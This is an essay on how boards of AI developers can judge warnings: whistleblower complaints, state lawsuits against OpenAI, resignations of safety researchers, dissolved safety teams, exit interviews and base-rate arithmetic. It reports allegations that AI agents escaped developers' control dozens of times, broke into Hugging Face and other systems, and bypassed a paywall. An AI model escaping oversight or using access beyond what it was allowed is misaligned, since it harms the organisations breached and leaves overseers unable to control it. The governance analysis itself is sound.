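In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the SEC might pay them. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

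The complaint was unusually easy to check because the evidence was OpenAI's own standard contracts, though the company's directors may never have read them. A board should treat an allegation like this as urgent even if the fine would be small, because a contract that scares employees into silence also keeps their warnings from directors.

### Florida's suit and the multistate inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that the free version has no age check. Federal rules require a company to get parents' consent before collecting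 personal information from children it actually knows to be under 13. The state also alleges that a man who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025 had asked ChatGPT how many deaths would make him notorious, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun minutes before the shooting.

Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from news stories, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. On children, the state argues that OpenAI must have known because the press had covered the subject widely. This argument would be weak in an oversight suit, because in the Regions case McCormick declined to assume that directors had learned of public information about other banks. A single internal estimate of the number of users under 13, with a date and a list of recipients, would be much stronger evidence.

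*OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, and that it cooperated with the police in both of the Florida shooting cases then in the news. OpenAI also said it had built age prediction and parental tools. Directors could check these claims by asking for the conversations and for the date when age prediction began to cover free accounts.

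Condon mainly reported on a subpoena that several states investigating harm to users had sent OpenAI that month, days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. A dozen attorneys general did not answer the Associated Press's questions about it. No public account describes what the states think OpenAI knew, so the inquiry adds little to the evidence of wrongdoing, but it does show directors that officials in several states consider harm to users worth investigating. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults.

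A separate group of 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman in August about the Hugging Face break-in. They told OpenAI to preserve all related materials, including any about other accounts or services the agents had used (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement that his state had joined, wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released". That mistake is a reason to check the other claims, but it doesn't affect the demand to keep records. A board should make sure the company complies with such a demand the day it arrives, because once staff or an automatic deletion rule have destroyed the logs, neither regulators nor directors can use them to find out what happened.

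### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California has stronger evidence, because some of it came from OpenAI. In its suit of November 16, 2026, the California Attorney General alleges that the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap does not prove concealment, since the company may have counted differently for the public or left out trivial cases. But OpenAI must have a list of the more than 80 incidents, and directors could ask for it.

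The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Under Delaware law, missing the signs would be carelessness at most, while directors who understood and ignored them may have acted in bad faith. Attorney General Rob Bonta was less careful in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He was not using the term in its Delaware sense, and he can win under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws without proving what directors knew.

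The complaint also differs from OpenAI's account of how the company learned of its loss of control. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own responders made the connection and then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in by then, so the two versions may be closer than they look. Timestamps on the internal alerts and the messages between the companies should settle the matter.

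OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It added that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 in these statements. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and heavily limited copies of other records. Companies often negotiate over what they must hand over, and OpenAI may have had good legal reasons to resist. Directors, unlike the state, can see the unredacted records.

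The suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, so after November 16 neither board can plausibly claim ignorance of the allegations. It seeks court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The more pressing legal question for directors is whether any of the roughly 80 incidents met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and, if so, whether the company reported it to the state on time.

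### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, also under California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended and know of no reliable way to control them.

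To show this knowledge, they quote the companies' leaders. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%. Such remarks show that the leaders took the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence against a board because they describe a general risk and identify no broken rule. They are more like the reports on Boeing's inexperienced workforce than Lee's complaint about overdraft fees.

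The complaint is more useful where it lists incidents. It alleges that agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, entered an Australian government health database and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. News reports attribute the first two incidents to OpenAI's models and the third to Anthropic's. Directors at those companies could check each incident without taking a view on whether AI will end the world.

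Unlike the state, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, as this law requires of all private plaintiffs. A dismissal for that reason would not show that the incidents never happened. Both November suits are too recent for a court to have tested their allegations.

The table lists what a director could ask for the day after each accusation arrived.

| Accusation | What to ask for | Answer that should worry the board |
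|---|---|---|
| SEC complaint, 2024 | The standard employment and exit agreements | Staff need permission to speak to a regulator. |
| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Internal estimates of users under 13, with dates and recipients | Managers had an estimate and did nothing with it. |
| Multistate subpoena, June 2026 | The list of requested documents | It concerns a problem that the board has never discussed. |
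| California's suit, November 2026 | The full list of incidents, and a legal assessment of each under SB 53 | Nobody assessed them. |
| Nonprofits' suit, November 2026 | The dates on which the company's own models caused the listed incidents, and on which staff found out | The company first heard of an incident from outsiders. |

### Who detects wrongdoing

Employees uncover a good deal of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where federal law often entitles whistleblowers to a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named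 employee, the employee alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for exposing the fraud.

The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated that about two thirds go undetected. They studied companies that came under unusual scrutiny because they had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Neither paper covers safety failures, which can be harder to spot in a company's accounts, so the figures should not be applied to AI laboratories. But the papers suggest that a board relying on auditors and regulators would miss much of what employees know.

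A rise in employees' complaints does not necessarily mean that a company is getting worse. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and smaller ones.

The effects were modest in the short run. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses it more than five-sixths of the others. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements.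 Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

These are correlations, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case the reports themselves prevent little. But companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, whereas they should have faced more if reports mainly reflected how much was wrong.

Few reports can be a bad sign. Suppose two laboratories each have 40 safety problems in a year. Staff at one report 30 of them, and staff at the other, who fear for their jobs, report five. The second board receives fewer reports but is in much greater danger. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with rapid growth, weaker governance or weaker internal controls are less likely to use their reporting systems actively. AI developers are growing rapidly. A hotline may also receive no reports because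 it doesn't work. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) is a field investigation of how such hotlines operate. A director can check their own company's hotline by submitting a test report and timing the answer.

In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), which sells hotline systems, Stubben and Welch cite research by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal that links external whistleblowing, by contrast, to more lawsuits and poorer performance later. Some employees report externally because managers ignored them, so a board that learns of an external complaint should find out whether the same person raised it internally first. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes work by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggesting that very large rewards for external reports can discourage employees and managers from talking to each other, which delays fixing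 problems.

### Whistleblower law and internal channels

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

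SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while preparing a launch may fall outside it. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected legal violation, but not those who report a danger they don't suspect is illegal. SB 53 also protects reports only to certain recipients, mainly the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, which could matter to someone in Tomek Korbak's position.

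The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even where no other law forbids the conduct. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

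The most important part of SB 53 for boards requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Anthropic's policy already provides for similar quarterly updates to its board. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published a full whistleblowing policy.

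The quarterly reports may still not reach the people best placed to act. The rule refers to the developer's directors. At OpenAI that most naturally means the company's board, so the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee would depend on Zico Kolter seeing the reports as an observer. At Google or SpaceX, the legal developer could be a subsidiary whose directors are managers, so a report could satisfy the statute without reaching the parent's board.

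SB 53 entitles an employee who makes an anonymous report to monthly updates on the investigation, but directors need to be told only every three months. An employee could therefore learn in February that managers had closed a case the board wouldn't hear about until April. A board can avoid this by asking to receive serious reports as soon as they arrive.

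## Resignations of safety staff and public letters

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so no director of either company could credibly claim to be unaware of it.

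Directors must know of a warning for it to be a red flag, but whether a resignation meets the other conditions depends on what the person alleges. Some people who resign make a claim about the whole industry, such as that nobody knows how to control very powerful AI. Others disagree with their company's strategy. A few report a specific failure, such as a skipped test. Only these reports come close to being a red flag, because directors can check them against a rule and the company's records.

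### Leike, Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

Jan Leike ran alignment research at OpenAI, the work of making models do what their developers intend, until he resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. Few people were better placed to judge, but he was mostly describing a dispute over strategy. His complaint about "processes" could mean that someone had skipped a required test, or only that his team had less support than he wanted.

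A director could have asked Leike which processes he meant. Months later, Fortune (2024) reported that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the week Leike left. Nine days may have been enough, and no law set a minimum, but a board can check that account by asking which tests the staff had planned and which they finished.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher whose work at Anthropic included deploying defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left the company in February 2026. In his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, and that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He alleged no specific failure.

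A footnote should interest a director more than any other part of the letter. In it, Sharma said he had written about those pressures in greater detail in two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and the other on internal transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. The agreements keep the documents from the public, but Anthropic's directors could have asked for both the same day.

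Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI that week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay that DT Next republished, she accepted that advertising can be a legitimate way to fund AI. She objected because people have told ChatGPT their most private thoughts, and advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first version to keep those promises but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules".

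That is a disagreement over strategy combined with a prediction. The essay also contains something closer to an allegation. OpenAI's principles rule out maximising users' engagement just to sell more advertising, and Hitzig wrote that the company reportedly already optimises for daily active users. She relied on press reports for this and did not say she had seen it herself. Directors could settle much of this by asking which measures the ChatGPT teams must improve to meet their targets.

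Coxon made the most alarming public statement of the four but criticised his own employer least. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had been at Anthropic for only four months after a longer spell at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

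In a lawsuit, those interviews would help Anthropic's directors a little, since a man who resigned in protest said he knew of no breach. But he was a pretraining researcher with four months at the company, and he might not have known if another team had dropped a test.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two employees still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic.

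Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of the percentage. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that the figure was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a company forecast. The estimate also reveals little about Anthropic in particular. Nolan notes that the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from humans losing control of advanced AI.

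Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful to a board, because he leads the work and directors can compare his account with what managers have told them. The two accounts need not conflict, since Anthropic's Risk Reports are about its models and Hubinger was writing about a system that nobody has built. But if managers had told the board that alignment was on track, directors would want to know why the person in charge of it disagreed.

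Directors can also follow up Coxon's claim that executives choose moderate words for the press and admit to more fear in private. They could ask each senior researcher, separately and without the chief executive present, what they expect to go wrong. If the answers were much more pessimistic than the board's papers, that would point to a failure in the company's reporting, which is the focus of the oversight duty.

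### A disputed dismissal

The departure that comes nearest to a red flag is OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in early January 2026, which got far less attention than Coxon's departure. OpenAI dismissed her over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that she had earlier opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

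The directors could look into the safeguards without deciding who was right about the dismissal, just as Regions' directors could have checked the overdraft fees without trusting the lawyer the bank had fired. The law forbids sexual material involving children, so a detailed report that ChatGPT's defences against it were failing could be a warning of lawbreaking, unlike Coxon's resignation. A board would need to know which safeguard Beiermeister thought inadequate, whether she had put her concern in writing, and how the safeguard performed in the most recent tests.

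| Person | Main claim | What a director could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI | Disagreement over strategy | A list of the safety processes he thought had suffered, with examples |
| Sharma, Anthropic | A claim about the world, and about pressure inside the company | His two internal documents |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Disagreement over strategy, and a prediction | The advertising rules, every change to them, and the product teams' targets |
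| Coxon, Anthropic | A claim about the industry | Any case in which staff shortened or skipped a safety review to save time |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI | Concerns about particular safeguards | Her written warnings and the test results |

### Two open letters

Thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. About half did not give their names. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose risks after other routes have failed. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee.

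The letter's thirteen signatories gave few details about danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in organiser Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with The New York Times. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter's central allegation was that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking, which would also explain the lack of detail. A director could check that allegation by reading the agreements, so the letter gave OpenAI's board a better lead than many much larger petitions would. Whistleblowers took a similar allegation to the SEC the following month.

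"Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, is one of the larger petitions. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work. As Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they do not ask any company to slow down now.

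The number of signatures is striking, but it provides almost no evidence about misconduct at any one company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
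| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The number of staff who sign a public letter is a poor measure of a company's wrongdoing. Anthropic had three times as many signatories as OpenAI, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month. The signatures more likely reflect how easy it is to sign once the chief executive has done so, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz also found SpaceX's AI business conspicuously missing from the list, but this hardly shows that its staff have no worries.

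The letter's content matters more than the number of signatures. It accuses no company of anything, so a director who reads it learns of a general risk and a request to the government. A far more serious warning would be a letter from five people who test one company's models for biological risks, saying that managers had released a model before the tests were finished, than this letter with 1,324 signatures.

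The statement's signatories say that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, and some of these signatories are officers who decide when to release a model. Directors can ask those officers whether competition has already changed a decision, and what the company would do if a model became too dangerous before governments had reached any agreement.

### Dissolved teams

OpenAI has broken up several safety teams since 2024. Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people. Both left in the same week, and OpenAI merged the team into its wider research. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams. In February 2026 it dissolved Mission Alignment, a team of seven formed in 2024 to keep the development of advanced AI true to the company's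 founding mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and took the title of chief futurist. He had left the company by August.

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the most important case, because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, soon after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. On August 18 a spokesperson told TNW that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for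 AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams now handle each risk, but disagree about whether to call that disbanding. TNW also gives the best argument for the change, which is that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who work beside the engineers may notice a problem sooner. In early August, OpenAI slowed down its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold, so the company could evidently still act on a warning.

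Still, dividing the work by subject can leave information scattered among staff, as had just happened at OpenAI. Before the Hugging Face attack, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what other staff had already seen. Someone has to combine such reports, and Jain may do so, since the specialists report to her. Directors would want to know whether she has enough staff for this and whether she can delay a release over a product manager's objection.

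In law, a reorganisation is an ordinary business decision and a yellow flag at most, but it could lead to a violation if it leaves a task with no one to do it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework however it arranges its staff, so the board should ask for a list of every task in the framework and who now does it. A task with no name beside it is a specific failure that directors can order managers to correct before the next release.

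### Turnover, pay offers and silence

Safety researchers also leave for the same reasons as everyone else. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines. In July 2026 she left that company, citing her health and a wish for a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff in February 2026, the same month as Sharma, because OpenAI had hired him to run Preparedness. VKTR lists his exit among several with ordinary explanations. After OpenAI reorganised that team, he stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. A simple tally of safety departures would include his exit from Anthropic but not OpenAI's breakup of his team.

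Figures for normal turnover are rough. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

More recent data from the research company Zeki compare hires with departures among researchers and advanced engineers. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind went from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The figures for 2025 were 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Such ratios are a poor guide to discontent because they depend heavily on hiring. If a company hires 220 people one year and 20 the next, and 10 people leave each year, its ratio falls from 22 to 2 even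 though departures haven't increased.

None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees. The best comparison is from 2024, when Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. An earlier Fortune report (2024) relied for its account of the departures on Kokotajlo, a critic of the company who had also resigned. Even so, OpenAI lost safety staff much faster than it lost recent hires, a third of whom left over a longer period, according to SignalFire. OpenAI's directors had good reason to ask why, even if each departure had an innocent explanation.

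Money affects both when people leave and what they say. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that. He had no Anthropic shares to protect, which makes his criticism of the company more credible. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised more harshly. Most leavers have different incentives. Someone who is about to gain ownership of their shares has a reason to stay and keep quiet until then, and someone who has just joined a rival may gain from criticising a former employer. Leike had worked for Anthropic for about two years when he told the Financial Times in August 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety.

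Exit agreements affect what departing employees say more than whether they leave. OpenAI once threatened to take back equity from departing employees who would not cooperate over their exit agreements, a policy that Altman abandoned in 2024. An employee in that position might say nothing, or might publish a letter general enough to avoid legal objections. A vague letter is therefore weak evidence that the writer had nothing specific to report. The public can't tell whether the writer is withholding details, but the company's directors can ask the writer directly.

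### An exit interview with a director

When someone leaves a senior or sensitive safety job, a director who is not a manager should offer to interview them, or send an outside lawyer who reports to the board. Human resources usually conducts exit interviews, but it answers to the managers whom the leaver may be criticising. A lawyer should explain at the start that their client is the company, not the leaver. The company should also confirm in writing that its confidentiality terms don't restrict what the leaver tells the board or a regulator, and that the leaver's answers won't affect their shares.

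General questions such as "Do you have any concerns about safety?" will produce general answers. These are more likely to turn up facts that a director can check:

- Which models, tests and safeguards did you work on yourself?
- Do you know of a test or safeguard that the company promised and did not deliver? When was that, and who else knew?
- Did anyone ask you to change, soften or delay a finding? Which document would show it?
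- Whom did you tell, and what happened next?
- What have you written that the board should read?
- Would you have stayed if one decision had gone differently? Which one?
- Where are you going next, and do you hold shares in this company or a competitor?

The last question helps the interviewer weigh the answers but is not a reason to dismiss them. Directors should also offer a second conversation about six months later, when the person has settled into a new job and has less to fear. They should make the same offer to people the company dismisses, such as Beiermeister or the three safety researchers who left OpenAI in October 2026, and to people it reassigns when it breaks up a team. Interviewing only people who leave would have missed Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, who never left OpenAI.

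These interviews carry a legal risk for directors. If a leaver describes how managers bypassed a safeguard that the company's framework requires, the board has the kind of warning that Regions received, and doing nothing becomes legally risky. But a board that skips the interviews for that reason looks worse in an information-systems claim, because it avoided learning about its company's central risk. It also gives up its best chance of fixing the problem before anyone is hurt.

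### Counting departures

The board should also see how many safety staff leave each quarter, next to the rate for the company's other researchers. The comparison matters because a rival's pay offers, or a date on which many shares vest, should affect both groups. If a laboratory has 80 safety staff and its other researchers leave at 15% a year, it should expect to lose about 12 safety staff a year, or three a quarter. Four departures in a quarter would mean little, but nine would be three times the expected number and would call for an explanation.

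One departure from a team of seven is a 14% loss, so for small teams a twelve-month total is more informative than a quarterly one. Managers should fix the list of safety jobs at the start of the year so that nobody can lower the count by renaming a team, and they should report transfers out of safety work separately from exits. The count should also show which of the people who left ran a required test or signed a risk assessment. Two such departures just before a launch may deserve a call from a director sooner than nine spread across junior staff.

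## Deciding which warnings need an inquiry

A board can't investigate every complaint and resignation it hears about. Directors have to estimate how likely a warning is to reflect a serious failure, then decide whether that chance justifies the time and money an inquiry would take. Doctors face the same problem when deciding which symptoms justify a test, and much of the method below comes from medicine.

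### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The base rate is how common a problem is before any warning arrives. A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a warning is if something is seriously wrong than if nothing is.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 AI laboratories (5%) have a serious failure that their directors don't know about. Suppose also that in a given year a safety researcher resigns publicly at 20% of these laboratories and at 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of two. There would then be 100 resignations at failing laboratories and 950 at the others. A director who knows only that a researcher has resigned publicly should put the chance of a hidden failure at 100 in 1,050, or about 10%.

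Suppose a compliance officer sends the board a detailed complaint, and such complaints occur at 40% of failing laboratories but only 2% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. The complaint then raises the chance that the laboratory is failing from about 5% to about 51%.

| What the board has received | Laboratories with a hidden failure | Laboratories without one | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
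| No warning yet | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| A public resignation | 100 | 950 | 10% |
| A detailed complaint | 200 | 190 | 51% |
| Both, from independent sources | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| A complaint whose writer then resigns | 100 | 95 | 51% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 2 for the resignation and by 20 for the complaint gives odds of 40 to 19, or a probability of 40/59, about 68%.

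The multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that once you know whether a laboratory has a hidden failure, learning of one signal doesn't change how likely the other is. In the table's last row they aren't independent, because the compliance officer resigns in public after complaining and getting no answer. People who feel ignored may leave whether or not they were right. If half of them do in either case, the resignation adds no evidence and the chance of a hidden failure stays at 51%. A director who multiplied anyway would count one person's opinion twice and get 68%.

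Counting the same source twice makes the error worse. If the same officer also sends an anonymous letter, and the board treats it as a second complaint with a ratio of 20, the estimate rises to 95%. Directors can easily make this mistake with lawsuits. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relied heavily on press reports that a director may already have counted.

### How much real signals are worth

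A resignation may deserve even less weight than it gets in the example. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied outside directors who left the boards of American companies. They counted a departure as a surprise if their statistical model had put the director's chance of staying another year above 75%. They then checked whether the company ran into trouble over the next 12 months, such as a lawsuit alleging securities fraud, a badly received takeover or a collapse in the share price.

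On average, 18.8% of companies had trouble of this kind in a year. A surprise departure raised the chance by about three percentage points, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.2. In the example, that would raise the chance of a hidden failure from 5% to only 6%. Departures that the model had predicted were not linked to a higher chance of trouble.

The departures probably didn't cause the trouble. Companies' results did not get worse after a director died, which is a surprise unrelated to the company's prospects. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that directors who leave unexpectedly often see bad news coming. They studied directors and financial trouble, though, and a researcher who ran a failed safety test may know far more than a part-time director. They also cite research finding that departing directors generally don't give their true reasons, so a board shouldn't rely much on a polite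 farewell letter.

Complaints made inside a company prove correct more often. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 44% of the allegations that investigators could resolve proved at least partly correct. The figure was 50% when reporters gave their names and 34% when they didn't. Investigators confirmed 69% of reports about product quality and safety.

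These figures come from a vendor, and many of the reports concerned rudeness at work, so the figures don't show how often a complaint reveals a serious failure. But they are evidence against assuming that a safety complaint is probably mistaken. Even anonymous reports are at least partly right about a third of the time. Investigators confirmed only 16% of retaliation claims, but retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal.

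### When an inquiry is worth its cost

A board inquiry is an examination that directors order and control, separate from management's own handling of the matter. It is worth holding when

chance of a failure × chance that the inquiry averts the loss × size of the loss > cost of the inquiry.

Suppose an inquiry costs $5 million and, if there is a failure, has a 50% chance of averting a $50 million loss. It would save an average of $25 million for each such failure, so it is expected to save more than it costs when the probability of a failure is above 20% ($5 million divided by $25 million). After the resignation, that probability is 10%, and the expected saving is $2.5 million, half the cost of the inquiry. After the complaint, the probability is 51%, and the expected saving is almost $13 million.

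The threshold falls quickly as the possible harm grows. If a hidden failure were certain to cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 1%. That is below the 5% chance the board started with, so directors should investigate before they receive any warning. Most hidden failures, however, would never cause the worst outcome. If only one in ten would cost $1 billion and the rest nothing, the average loss would be $100 million and the threshold 10%, which is about the board's estimate after the resignation. For the gravest risks, regular outside audits make more sense than waiting for somebody to resign.

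The threshold for an inquiry also depends on whose losses directors count. Suppose a failure would cost the company $50 million and people outside it another $450 million. A board that counts only the company's loss will wait until the chance of failure reaches 20%, while one that counts everyone's will act at 2%. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh outsiders' interests, so the lower threshold is closer to their duty.

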